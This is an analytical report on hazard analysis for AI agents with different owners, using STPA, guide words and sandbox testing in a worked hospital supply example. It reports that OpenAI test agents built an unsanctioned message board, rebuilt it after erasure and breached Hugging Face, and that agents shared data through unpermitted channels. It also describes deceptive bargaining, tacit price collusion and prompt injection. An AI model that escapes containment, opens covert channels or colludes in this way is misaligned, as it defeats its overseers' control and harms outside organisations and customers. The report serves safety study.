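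The authority can be a customer or a network operator instead of a government. The quarry company can write early notice of changes into the maintenance contract, and an operator that controls access to a network can refuse to connect anyone who will not report incidents. This works as long as the other owners need the contract or connection more than they dislike the condition. It is much harder to impose such conditions on a supplier that has thousands of customers and can do without any one of them.

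Where nobody has that kind of leverage, an owner has to rely on measures at its own interfaces. It can reject messages that fall outside the limits it analyzed, keep a safe way to disconnect, and repeat its analysis when a connected system starts to behave differently. None of these measures would have helped the destroyer, because the position report its crew received was wrong but looked normal.

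## AI agents and services as independently owned parts

A company that connects its purchasing agent to a supplier's sales agent is in much the same position as the destroyer's crew. Each company can inspect only its own agent. The sales agent can send a quotation in the right format but with the wrong delivery date, and the purchasing agent can place an order based on it.

Whether two agents form a system of systems depends mostly on who runs them. A purchasing agent that trades with a sales agent has operational independence because it can still compare prices in catalogs if the sales agent disappears. It has managerial independence because its owner runs it for the owner's purposes and can change or withdraw it at any time. The pair also has Maier's other three characteristics: the agents exchange only information, produce trades that neither could make alone, and keep changing.

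Many multi-agent systems are not systems of systems. For example, a coding assistant may start several helper agents that work on parts of a task in parallel. One company controls all of them, and the helpers exist only for that task, so the assistant and its helpers are a single system with many components.

A business usually rents the language model inside its agent from a vendor, which updates the model for all its customers. In a hazard analysis, the vendor looks more like another independent owner, because it can change the model for reasons unrelated to the business. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report by Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, instead treats the business and its vendor as jointly deploying one agent, which makes sense for assigning responsibility.

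### Three tiers of governance

Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that binds all the agents in an interaction. Under singular governance, one organization controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organizations bring their agents into a shared environment and accept common rules, which they negotiate among themselves or take from a mediator such as a marketplace. Open environments have no common rules, and an agent may not know who owns the agent it is dealing with, or whether it is dealing with a person.

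| Tier | Failures between agents | Failures of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Misread handoffs; early errors that pass down a chain; groups that converge on a wrong answer; private data that leaks between tasks | Reviewers who cannot keep up; agents that carry out requests from agents without the necessary permission |
| Federated | Words with different meanings for each owner; malicious instructions that spread; deceptive bargaining; collusion; overuse of shared resources; many agents reacting at once | Logs that stop at each organization's boundary; unauthorized deals that an owner cannot reverse alone |
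| Open | One agent posing as many; compromised public tools; a few agents gaining lasting influence over shared infrastructure | No body that issues identities; agents that copy themselves and outlive their task |

The failures accumulate, so a marketplace can have all the problems of the first two rows. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer mistakenly authorizes its agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers, then lowers the limit to $10,000. The negotiation takes several days, and the agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If the seller were another department of the same company, a manager could cancel the order. But the seller is another company, which may already be acting on the deal, so the buyer has to go through the marketplace's dispute process.

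A company may also move into a higher tier without changing anything or noticing. A customer-service agent designed for conversations with people becomes part of a system with several owners as soon as a customer sends an AI agent to deal with it.

Much of this is still a forecast. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few were deliberately connecting agents even internally, and that public-facing agents mostly had narrow tasks. In their example of automated purchasing, a system negotiates with people at Walmart's suppliers rather than other agents. Open environments are developing faster in some respects. In January 2026, Mastercard launched a service in Australia that lets some cardholders authorize agents to make purchases. Agents also increasingly write the tools that other agents use. Reid and colleagues cite work by the UK's AI Security Institute that found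 signs of AI authorship in 6 percent of one common type of agent tool in early 2025 and 62 percent a year later.

### How the tiers compare with the four types

The following comparison with the four types of system of systems is an interpretation made here and does not come from Reid and colleagues.

| Tier | Closest type | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Singular | Directed | An outside vendor may change the model |
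| Federated, with rules set by a platform | Acknowledged | The owners may be rivals |
| Federated, with rules agreed among members | Collaborative | A contract can bind the members |
| Open, among owners who adopt voluntary standards | Collaborative | Agents that ignore the standards use the same network |
| Open, among everyone else | Virtual | Little difference |

The match is weakest for marketplaces. The owners in an acknowledged system of systems broadly support its objectives. Buyers and sellers want the marketplace to keep running, but each would like a better price at the other's expense. No owner in an air defense network benefits from a wrong position report, but a sales agent that overstates its stock may win the order.

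An analyst therefore has to consider false messages sent because they benefit the sender, as well as those caused by faults. The seller may not have intended any deception. Its managers may have promised to deal fairly but told the agent only to get the best price, and the agent may bluff because its instructions don't forbid it.

A marketplace has an advantage over many older systems of systems because its operator can exclude people. The operator can therefore require common message formats, shared logs and joint testing as conditions of access. In an open environment, nobody can impose such conditions on everyone.

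### Messages without a fixed vocabulary

Redmond's missile-defense trial had seven message names, so an engineer could apply every guide word to every message. But AI agents often write to one another in ordinary language, so nobody can list every possible message in advance.

Reid and colleagues illustrate the problem with a travel booking. A contractor asks a company's assistant for a flight to a conference in Sydney. The assistant passes on an accurate request to a booking agent but leaves out the departure city and the class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual choices for the company's travelers, who are mostly executives at head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the assistant had to fill in a form, the booking agent would find two empty fields and ask about them.

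Forms bring back part of the fixed list that older methods rely on, and Reid and colleagues recommend them at every handoff. But two owners can still read the same field differently. One company may take "deadline" to mean the day goods leave the warehouse, while the other takes it to mean the day they arrive. This is an old kind of hazard, which Redmond calls an interoperability hazard, but free text greatly increases the number of places where it can occur.

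Free text also mixes information with instructions. A radar track sent to a command center contains only data, even if the data is wrong. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and a supplier's document as text, so it may follow an instruction planted in the document. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025), a conceptual paper that reports no experiments, describes how one agent can pass such an instruction on to others, after which content checks at individual interfaces no longer contain the problem. Reid and colleagues cite a risk assessment that counted 506 attempts to manipulate agents with such instructions in 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, though many may have had no effect.

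A false statement can also spread without any attacker. In AI Village, a public experiment run by the nonprofit Sage, agents using models from several companies share a chat and a file system. In 2025, four of them were organizing an event when one, using OpenAI's o3 model, referred to a nonexistent list of 93 contacts. Another agent looked for the list and created an empty file with a matching name. The agents then treated the file as proof that the list was real. They each spent more than eight hours over four days searching for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list. Checking the format of their messages would not have caught the error.

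Reid and colleagues cite a study in which poor coordination, such as withholding information or not asking for clarification, caused about a third of failures in multi-agent systems. They apply this figure to agents with a single owner, who can at least test the agents together. Agents from different companies may interact for the first time in a real transaction.

### A new model behind the same interface

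A vendor can replace the model inside an agent without changing the agent's address, message formats or permissions. The new model might change the agent's behavior in many small ways at once, such as how readily it accepts a price or whether it asks about an empty field. A timer could have detected the quarry contractor's slower connection, but no single measurement would reveal all of these changes.

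In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Agreeing too readily would be a nuisance in a chat, but it could be dangerous in an agent that checks another agent's work.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives more recent evidence that training can change behavior that developers did not mean to change. In a training run that contributed to an unreleased research model, agents increasingly shared data with each other through channels they had no permission to use. OpenAI thinks this developed out of other training in which agents were supposed to cooperate. The research model and GPT-5.6 Sol later took part in the same security tests, and agents using the research model did most of the damage. The two groups may have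 differed in other ways, such as how much computing they used, so this was not a controlled comparison. Still, an owner could have swapped one model for the other without changing any interface.

None of this shows how often a routine update creates a hazard for a connected company. To find out, someone would have to run the same tasks with agents from several owners before and after a series of updates. An owner can often keep using a fixed version of a model until the vendor retires it, but cannot make anyone else do the same.

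### Different owners, same mistakes

Two agents that reach the same conclusion independently give better evidence than one. But agents from different owners may not be independent, because they may use the same model or models trained on much of the same text.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared language models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

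| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Reid and colleagues quote the 60 percent figure as if it covered more than 350 models, but it comes from the smaller leaderboard.

The questions themselves explain part of this agreement. If one wrong answer is especially tempting, people who have never met will choose it too, so random choice is a weak comparison. But when an owner uses one model to check another, the check fails if both give the same wrong answer, whatever the reason.

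Using models from different vendors only somewhat reduces shared errors. On HELM, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more often than two otherwise similar models from different companies. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average models. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company added 6.6 points and a shared architecture added 7.6, while the same increase in accuracy added 5. An owner who wants a second opinion will probably choose another very good model, which is likely to share many of the first one's mistakes.

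More recent measurements also suggest that models share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. The vote could have done worse simply because the other models were weaker, so the 87 percent figure is more direct evidence of shared errors. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and the paper infers that the models collectively know the answers. That inference is doubtful, because 15 random guesses among four options would include at least one correct answer about 98.7 percent of the time.

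*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) examined forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. Suppose three forecasters have errors of the same typical size, and each pair has correlation r. The variance of their average error, as a fraction of one forecaster's variance, is

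(1 + 2r)/3

This is 33 percent if the models' errors are independent, but about 85 percent if they are correlated at r = 0.77, so consulting all three models is about as informative as consulting 1.2 independent forecasters.

The paper compares the correlation of 0.77 with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that an earlier study found among people. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the correlation depends partly on which questions the forecasters answer. When something unlikely happens, for example, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. A fair comparison would give people and models the same questions.

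The risk that a cross-check between two models misses an error depends on how often both are wrong and how often their wrong answers match. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) combines these factors by measuring the share of cases with at least one wrong answer in which both models give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each misread 10 percent of contracts, and when both misread the same contract, they reach the same wrong reading 60 percent of the time. If their errors are independent, both misread 1 percent of contracts and reach the same wrong reading on 0.6 percent. If their models share weaknesses and both misread 5 percent, they reach the same wrong reading on 3 percent. Comparing the two readings would then miss five times as many errors, even though each agent is as accurate as before.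 Among contracts that at least one agent misreads, the share that the comparison misses would rise from about 3 percent to 20 percent.

This is the same problem as a shared power supply in a fault tree, but the shared cause is harder to find. An engineer can trace two power cables back to one source, but a company often cannot find out which model another company's agent uses. Even two models with different names may fail on the same contract.

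### Channels nobody designed

In a proximity hazard, harm travels outside any defined interface, as when a ship's radar affects a nearby weapon. Unlike a radar, an AI agent that is stuck on a task may try other routes.

In July 2026, OpenAI tested the hacking skills of several models, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. It started tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unsanctioned message board. Between July 8 and 13, these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and gained access to its internal systems.

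The message board was an improvised use of an internal service that supplied the agents with software. A table of intended connections, like Redmond's, would have linked each agent to this service but not to any other agent. However, two agents can communicate through any place where both can leave something, even if its designers didn't intend it.

According to OpenAI, agents began leaving one another notes in May, and a team noticed some of this activity later that month. The people who dealt with an outage of the service in early July did not know how significant the activity was. They rebuilt the service, which erased the board and closed the channel, but agents had created a new board by July 8.

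The agents' tasks help explain their persistence. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from those 198. In their recorded reasoning, the agents also wrongly assumed that the scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scoring worked. OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to copy. It adds that the effort did not improve their scores, because the scoring program did not check how they had obtained their answers.

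Wijk and colleagues doubt that any one agent could have achieved alone what the agents achieved together, so this was emergent behavior in the engineering sense. The agents were less orderly than the "sprawling hierarchy" described in Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). One agent acted as a coordinator, but only 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it. Agents also duplicated work and interfered with one another.

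The numbers depend on data that OpenAI supplied. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company, took no payment from it and received more than a thousand full transcripts. OpenAI could remove nonpublic information from their report, but Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the removals they mark in the text, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not check OpenAI's account of the incident.

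Models from several other laboratories also reached real organizations' systems during misconfigured tests in 2026. The tests of Meta's and Google's models involved the same outside evaluator.

### One owner's agents or several?

All 1,200 agents in the attack on Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI, so the attack is not an example of what could go wrong between different companies' agents. Containment and detection failed inside one organization. In Reid and colleagues' scheme, the agents were under singular governance. OpenAI needed nobody's permission to stop them, and it began to do so on July 19, when a security alert led it to investigate.

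| Case | Whose agents | Where ownership was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | OpenAI's | Between OpenAI and the companies whose systems its agents entered |
| Misconfigured tests, 2026 | Those of the laboratory or evaluator running each test | Between the testers and the organizations the models reached; for Meta and Google, an outside evaluator was also involved |
| AI Village, 2025 | One operator's, using models from several companies | Between the operator and the companies that made the models |
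| Moltbook, 2026 | Those of many different people | Throughout |

Divided ownership affected the response to the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on July 20. In the four days between, Hugging Face knew about the attack, but OpenAI had the records that explained it. The controllers in Karlsruhe and Zurich were in a similar position before the collision at Überlingen, though they had minutes instead of days.

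Ownership is divided differently when an outside evaluator tests a model. Suppose the laboratory supplies the model and the evaluator supplies the simulated network. If each assumes the other has blocked internet access, neither will check. An evaluator that works for several laboratories could repeat this mistake with each of them.

Of the four cases, only Moltbook involved agents from many owners, and it is hard to establish who those owners are. Reid and colleagues report that researchers could trace more than 1.5 million registered agents to only about 17,000 people, an average of nearly 90 agents each. Counting the agents that endorse a product could therefore make one person's opinion look like the opinion of many people.

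### Agents that act for different parties

The best-documented incident involved one owner's agents, so much of the evidence about divided ownership comes from experiments. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which employers use language models to rank applicants. They had 20 models from five companies rate 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions. Up to 20 employers offered the same job, and each chose one of the models at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that model rated highest.

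If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview anywhere, because they would have to miss the top quarter 20 times in a row. When language models did the ranking, about 20 percent got none. No employer did anything unusual, and auditing one employer could not have revealed this figure.

Some of those rejections may have been deserved. If 20 perfect recruiters agreed on who was best, they would interview the same people, and 75 percent of applicants would get no interviews. The 20 percent figure therefore reflects both accurate agreement and shared mistakes. To separate the two, Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the pairings by hand and compared their ratings with the models'. When one model rated an applicant higher or lower than the researchers did, other models tended to do the same, with a typical correlation of about 0.65. This suggests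 that shared mistakes matter, if one accepts the researchers' ratings as the standard.

The employers in this simulation never interact, but agents in other experiments do. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which agents played the party game Werewolf, where a few players secretly work against the rest. The deceivers won 70 percent of the games, although the game is roughly balanced when competent people play it. Reid and colleagues also describe GovSim, a simulation in which language models share a renewable resource such as a fishery. With neutral instructions, the models usually exhausted the resource quickly, even though they could have harvested it sustainably. It is uncertain how well either result applies to commercial agents, because a company can give its agent better instructions and limit what it may do.

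Pricing has the clearest connection to existing markets. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them $6, and 100 customers a day buy from whichever is cheaper. If both charge $10, they split the customers and each earns $200 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $9 gets all 100 customers and earns $300 a day until the other seller matches the cut, after which each earns $150. If the other seller matches the next day, the first seller has lost its extra $100 by the end of the third day. After that, it earns $50 a day less than if both had kept charging $10. If the other seller's agent matches within an hour, the first seller earns less than $200 even on the first day.

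An agent that tracks these results can stop cutting prices without messaging its competitor, and customers keep paying $10. Reid and colleagues report that language-model agents have reached such prices in simulations. For real markets, they cite a study of German filling stations, where margins rose by roughly 36 percent in areas with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing software. That software did not use language models, and the stations chose when to adopt it, so other changes may explain part of the increase.

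A hazard analysis by either seller would probably miss this outcome. Both agents work as specified, no message is wrong, and the sellers' profits go up. Customers bear the loss but own neither agent, so the analysis would include it only if a marketplace operator or a regulator added it.

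## Applying the methods to AI agents

Two detailed attempts to analyze the hazards of language-model agents cover only agents under a single organization, so they leave out conflicts like the one between the two sellers and their customers. One applies STPA, and the other recommends testing in stages. A third study starts from harm to society as a whole.

### STPA inside an AI company

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies STPA to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. AI companies' published safety frameworks mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways to identify hazards, but Mylius found no framework that describes a structured method in detail.

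His example is an AI company that uses an agent for its own research. The agent can read and change company code and browse the web. The company does not know how far it can trust the agent, so people and other software check its work. The setting comes from other researchers' earlier sketch of a safety case.

Mylius follows the same four steps as the quarry analysis:

1. He lists six losses and takes 18 hazards from an assumed threat model, then concentrates on one of each. The loss is the company's intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside.
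2. He draws the control structure of the whole company, with people, teams and language models as controllers.
3. He goes through the control actions and lists the ways each could be unsafe.
4. He picks four of the resulting unsafe control actions as illustrations and writes scenarios that explain how each could come about.

The causes in these scenarios fall into five kinds.

| Kind of cause | Example |
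|---|---|
| Human | Designers assume that the agent cannot persuade a reviewer to approve bad work |
| Organizational | Security staff lack the authority to stop the agent when research managers object |
| Operational | Pressure to finish research conflicts with security rules |
| Technical | A bug makes a software safeguard ineffective |
| Feedback | Nothing confirms that the safeguard worked |

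Mylius concludes that STPA can find causes that unstructured analysis "may" miss. His caution is justified, because he had little to compare his results with. His analysis spells out causes that the earlier safety-case sketch did not, but the sketch was never meant to be exhaustive. No second team analyzed the same company in a workshop without STPA to provide a comparison. An experienced team might well have thought of some of the same causes, such as pressure from managers.

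Two of his four examples also fit the method poorly. In one, a program activates a safeguard that has no effect, and in the other, a review wrongly approves the agent's work. Both are reasons why a proper command does not have the intended result, so they belong in the fourth step. They are just as worth fixing if they are put in the third step, but putting them there would affect any comparison of the number of unsafe actions in two analyses.

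Mylius acknowledges that STPA takes time and training and relies on expert judgment, and that other systematic methods might find the same causes. He cites a trial at Google that took two engineers five months of part-time work. Google estimated that doing the analysis earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, but it is Google's own estimate and concerns the reliability of its services, not AI. Mylius recommends trying STPA on a real AI system and comparing the effort it takes and its results with those of current methods.

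Every controller in his diagrams belongs to the same company. If the analysis shows that security staff need more authority, the company's directors can give it to them, but a hospital has no such power over its supplier's staff.

### Scenarios of harm to society

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) considers harm that could affect a large part of society. The study, done for the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, introduces Agentology, a graphical language with two types of diagram for illustrating how AI systems interact and what patterns of behavior result.

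They develop two scenarios with five such patterns. The first scenario is a smart grid, an electricity network that uses data and automated control to match supply with demand. It contains four patterns:

- Trading agents all move in the same direction and make prices volatile.
- Agents keep energy prices high without an explicit agreement.
- Agents of different kinds interact and make the market chaotic.
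- Agents develop their own ways of communicating.

The second scenario concerns social welfare and has one pattern, implicit social scoring. Social scoring means rating people by their behavior and treating them according to the rating.

Starting from society's losses helps with the problem of the two sellers, because the list covers losses to people who own none of the agents. It can also add the losses that Redmond's method leaves out. But a scenario shows only that a harm is conceivable. Darius and colleagues describe their approach as exploratory, and someone would still have to estimate how likely each pattern is in a particular market. They present the diagrams as illustrations of patterns, so finding the patterns depends on the scenarios and their review of earlier research.

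### Testing in stages

The Gradient Institute's first report on the subject covers organizations that control all their own agents. In it, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, recommend four stages of testing, each with more exposure to real consequences than the last:

1. Simple simulations test how agents coordinate and handle trade-offs.
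2. Sandbox tests put the agents in a realistic but isolated environment.
3. A pilot uses them for real work on a small scale, with extra safeguards and supervision.
4. Full deployment continues with monitoring and a way to report new kinds of failure.

If the results of one stage contradict those of an earlier one, the organization investigates before going further. This order limits the damage from surprises, but a pilot can still mislead because its extra supervisors may resolve misunderstandings between agents without anyone noticing how often they do it. Those misunderstandings can then cause harm once the supervisors leave.

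In one example, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a number, and the purchasing, production and logistics agents act on the wrong forecast. The test team first measures how reliably the forecasting agent reads charts and different number formats, such as "105K" and "105.000,00". It then puts one wrong number into a sandbox and adds up the cost of the unnecessary materials, overtime and transport. Finally, the team times how long a manager takes to trace the problem back to that number.

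This is a good test of one company's agents, but it requires all of them to be available. In the institute's 2026 report, Reid and colleagues extend the approach to agents belonging to different owners. They propose that organizations that share a marketplace also share a test environment, and that the marketplace's rules require them to take part. They present this as a control that organizations could adopt and report no trial results.

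### A hospital's supply chain with five owners

None of these studies shows how the older methods would work on agents from several companies, so this section compares the methods using an invented example. Five agents, each with a different owner, keep a hospital supplied with infusion fluid. The loss to prevent is a patient going without treatment because the fluid has run out.

| Owner | Task of its agent | Messages it sends to the purchasing agent |
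|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Purchasing | None |
| Supplier | Sales | Quotation; order confirmation |
| Carrier | Delivery | Expected delivery time; proof of delivery |
| Payment company | Payment | Payment status |
| Forecasting firm | Stock forecasts | Stock forecast |

The purchasing agent therefore receives six types of message. Suppose that each of the other four agents also receives six, and that every message is a form with fixed fields.

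### Guide words for agents' messages

If each owner's team carries out an interface analysis like Redmond's on its own agent, applying 13 guide words to six messages gives 78 single deviations per agent, or 390 across the five agents. Reviewing them at one minute each would take six and a half hours.

For two faulty messages at once, there are 15 ways to choose the messages, and each can go wrong in 13 ways, so each agent has

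15 × 13 × 13 = 2,535

unordered pairs. The five agents together have 12,675, which would take about 211 hours. That is tedious but feasible.

One premise of the method also holds for AI agents, since an owner can describe its own agent without seeing anyone else's, and a program can join the descriptions into chains. Redmond's teams had to estimate how often a system would pass on a fault, but the hospital can measure this for its agent. Suppose the hospital needs 1,200 bags and the forecast says 120. The hospital can send its agent this forecast 100 times, in otherwise realistic conversations. If the agent queries the number 97 times and places the small order three times, the estimated probability of passing on the fault is 3 percent, though with so few trials the true figure could be anywhere from about 1 to 8 percent. Testing all 390 single deviations this way takes 39,000 trials, which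 computers can run unattended.

The assumption that the analyst has a complete list of messages and senders fails for AI agents. If the agents write in ordinary language, the analyst can only sort likely messages by purpose. With 20 purposes instead of six types, each agent has 260 single deviations and 32,110 pairs of deviations, nearly 13 times as many pairs as before. These numbers are only a guess, because one message can serve several purposes or one that nobody expected. For example, an order confirmation might mention in its last sentence that the supplier has substituted a fluid of a different strength.

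The count also grows if agents may join at will. Suppose each agent receives a number of message types proportional to the number of other agents.

| Agents | Message types into each | Single deviations, all agents | Pairs, all agents | Hours for the pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 390 | 12,675 | 211 |
| 9 | 12 | 1,404 | 100,386 | 1,673 |
| 21 | 30 | 8,190 | 1,543,815 | 25,730 |

One person would need about 13 working years to analyze the pairs among 21 agents, and the table would be out of date as soon as another agent joined.

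As in STPA, the analyst can save work by modeling roles instead of individual companies, as long as the agents in a role behave alike. A language model could also go through the pairs. Mylius suggests that language models could take on part of an STPA because the method divides the work into small, well-defined tasks, and guide words divide it in the same way. But a model that screens pairs for danger may have the same blind spots as the agents it is screening. Mylius also cites researchers who advise treating the use of language models in safety arguments as experimental until someone has validated it.

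### Typed messages and registered agents

Typed messages, which are forms with fixed fields, restore the analyst's list but do not solve the problem of the "deadline" field. Reid and colleagues propose an agreed vocabulary for important terms. They also suggest that both agents write out the terms of a deal in a structured form before committing, so that people or software can compare the two versions.

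A more basic objection is that a form can carry only what its designers thought of. If the order confirmation has no field for substitutions, the sales agent may have no way to report that the fluid is a different strength. Designers often add a notes field for such cases, but that brings free text back. A safer rule is that an agent must stop and call a person when its information does not fit the form. This rule slows trade, and it works only if the agent recognizes that the information matters.

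Registration addresses the problem of agents that join at will. A marketplace could admit only agents whose owners have identified themselves and supplied an interface model, then rerun the search whenever one joins. This seems practical where one company controls access. Reid and colleagues point out that technical standards for agents' identities exist, but no widely trusted body issues those identities in open environments. Withdrawing an identity is also difficult without a central authority. Current systems rely on identities that expire quickly, which suits short tasks better than agents that run for months.

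Even with a good register, the hospital can look up who owns an agent but not how the agent will behave. If the register doesn't tie each agent to a verified person or company, one seller can register ten agents and pass for ten independent suppliers. A hospital that is nearly out of fluid will also want to buy from anyone who has some, registered or not. If it buys from an unregistered seller, an agent that nobody has analyzed enters the system when mistakes are most dangerous.

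### Two agents that misjudge each other

Now suppose that all messages are typed, all agents are registered and no message is wrong. On Monday morning the hospital has enough fluid for four days. As a precaution, its staff have placed a backup order with a wholesaler that does not use agents, due on Thursday. The following happens:

- On Monday, the purchasing agent orders from the supplier and receives a confirmation. It cancels the backup order. The payment company starts a routine check that takes two days.
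- On Tuesday, another hospital pays for the same fluid, and the sales agent lets it have the stock.
- On Wednesday morning, the payment clears, but the supplier has nothing left. The hospital has fluid for two days, and a new order from the wholesaler takes five.

The hospital therefore has no fluid for three days. In STPA, the unsafe control action is the purchasing agent cancelling the backup order while nobody has reserved stock for the hospital. It happens because the agents act on two mistaken assumptions.

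| Agent | What it assumes about the other | What the other does |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing | The sales agent reserves stock when it confirms an order | The sales agent reserves stock when payment clears |
| Sales | The purchasing agent keeps a backup order until payment clears | The purchasing agent cancels it on confirmation |

Correcting either belief would have prevented the shortage. If the purchasing agent had known when the supplier reserves stock, it would have kept the backup order. If the sales agent had known that the hospital had no backup, it could have held the stock or sent a warning.

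The first remedy is a constraint that the purchasing agent must not cancel a backup order until it receives a message that the stock is reserved. This needs a new message type and the supplier's cooperation. The hospital can also act alone by keeping its backup order until the fluid arrives.

STPA's central idea, that harm can arise while every part works, applies to AI agents without change. Its instruction to examine each controller's model of the others is more useful here than in the quarry, because agents constantly act on assumptions about one another. Those assumptions are hard to identify, however. In an ordinary purchasing program, an engineer can find the line of code that cancels the backup order when the status changes to "confirmed". A language model has no such line, and whether it treats "confirmed" as "reserved" may vary between conversations, depending on its training, its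 instructions and what has been said so far.

The analyst can ask the agent, but Reid and colleagues warn in their 2025 report that a model's account of its reasoning may be a plausible explanation instead of a description of how it reached its decision. They describe a test that relies less on such accounts, in which each agent predicts what another will do next and the testers compare the prediction with what happens. The hospital could ask its agent what the sales agent will do if another customer pays first. If the answer is "keep our stock", the hospital has found the mistaken belief before it causes a shortage.

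This test has weaknesses too. The analyst has to think of the question. Asking it may alert the agent to a risk it would otherwise have ignored, so it behaves more carefully in the test than at work. The supplier also has to let its agent take part, or at least say when it reserves stock.

### Limited permissions

STPA's third step starts from a list of control actions, but a general-purpose agent may not have such a list. An agent with a web browser and an email account can do almost anything a clerk can do. Limiting its permissions makes the list finite. For example, the hospital might allow its agent only to request quotations, place orders up to a set amount and cancel orders. An analyst can then check each action for the four ways it could be unsafe.

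This would also ease an approval problem that Reid and colleagues describe in their 2026 report. Risk assessors are used to approving a defined set of activities, but they cannot list everything a general-purpose agent might do, so many such systems never get beyond the experimental stage.

Narrow limits make an agent less useful outside routine work. A hospital's purchasing agent, for example, could not look for an unfamiliar supplier during a shortage, when the hospital most needs help. Reid and colleagues raise the possibility of having the agent submit its plans for approval, so that it can propose unusual actions without being free to take them. Someone then has to read the plans, and a busy reviewer may approve them out of habit.

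Limits also do little to prevent permitted actions at the wrong time. Canceling an order and selling stock to a customer who has paid are both ordinary actions, and no sensible set of permissions would have ruled out either. Reid and colleagues advise organizations to consider what their agents could do in combination as well as individually, but here the agents have five owners, and nobody has a list of all the permissions.

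### Running the real agents together

AI agents make simulation easier in one respect, because engineers can run the actual agents instead of writing rules to represent them, which was one of the main sources of error in older simulations. In a sandbox for the hospital example, the warehouse, trucks and bank would be simulated, but the five agents would use their real models, instructions, tools and memory. Engineers wouldn't have to know in advance whether the purchasing agent treats "confirmed" as "reserved", because they could observe what it does in the test.

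A sandbox could also reveal hazards that develop over weeks. Suppose ten hospitals each use 100 bags a week, and all of them cautiously keep a backup order until the fluid arrives. Suppliers and wholesalers now receive orders for 2,000 bags a week, although patients use only 1,000. A forecasting agent that counts orders would estimate that demand had doubled and predict a shortage. The purchasing agents might respond by ordering more, which would raise the next forecast. When the deliveries arrived, the hospitals would cancel their backup orders, and demand would appear to fall sharply.

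Each hospital's rule is sensible on its own, and analysts doing an STPA for one hospital would probably recommend it. An analyst could work out the feedback loop on paper, but whether it grows or dies away depends on how strongly the agents react to a forecast. That is hard to guess, but analysts can easily observe it in a sandbox.

The first drawback is expense. Suppose that one simulated week for the five agents takes 200 calls to language models at 2 cents each, or $4. To be 95 percent confident that a shortage occurs in fewer than 1 week in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 simulated weeks without one, which cost $12,000. A hospital group could afford this, but it covers only one combination of versions. If each owner might be running either of two versions of its agent, there are 32 combinations, and testing them all costs $384,000. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible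 states grows rapidly with the number of agents, and that identical starting conditions can lead to different outcomes, so testers must repeat runs.

The second difficulty is getting the other owners to cooperate, because a faithful test needs their agents. If a supplier refuses to take part, the hospital can build a stand-in for the supplier's sales agent, but Reid and colleagues also consider this less valid than joint testing. In this example, the stand-in could easily fail to reveal the hazard, because the hospital's engineers share their agent's assumption that a confirmed order is reserved and would probably build a stand-in that reserves stock on confirmation.

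### When a model changes

A sandbox result applies only to the agents that took part. Reid and colleagues (2025) warn that changing the wording of an agent's instructions or adding a tool in effect creates a different agent. An engineer who replaces a valve with one of the same rating has good physical reasons to expect the rest of the analysis to hold. Nobody can yet give comparable reasons for a language model, as the GPT-4o update showed when it made the model unexpectedly agreeable.

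One fix is to repeat the tests after every update. If each of the five owners changes its model or instructions four times a year, that means 20 rounds of testing a year, which cost $240,000 at the prices above. If a round takes a week and the changes come at unrelated times, there is about a 32 percent chance that another change arrives before the round ends. Retesting also requires the owners to announce their changes, and a supplier may not know that its own vendor has made one.

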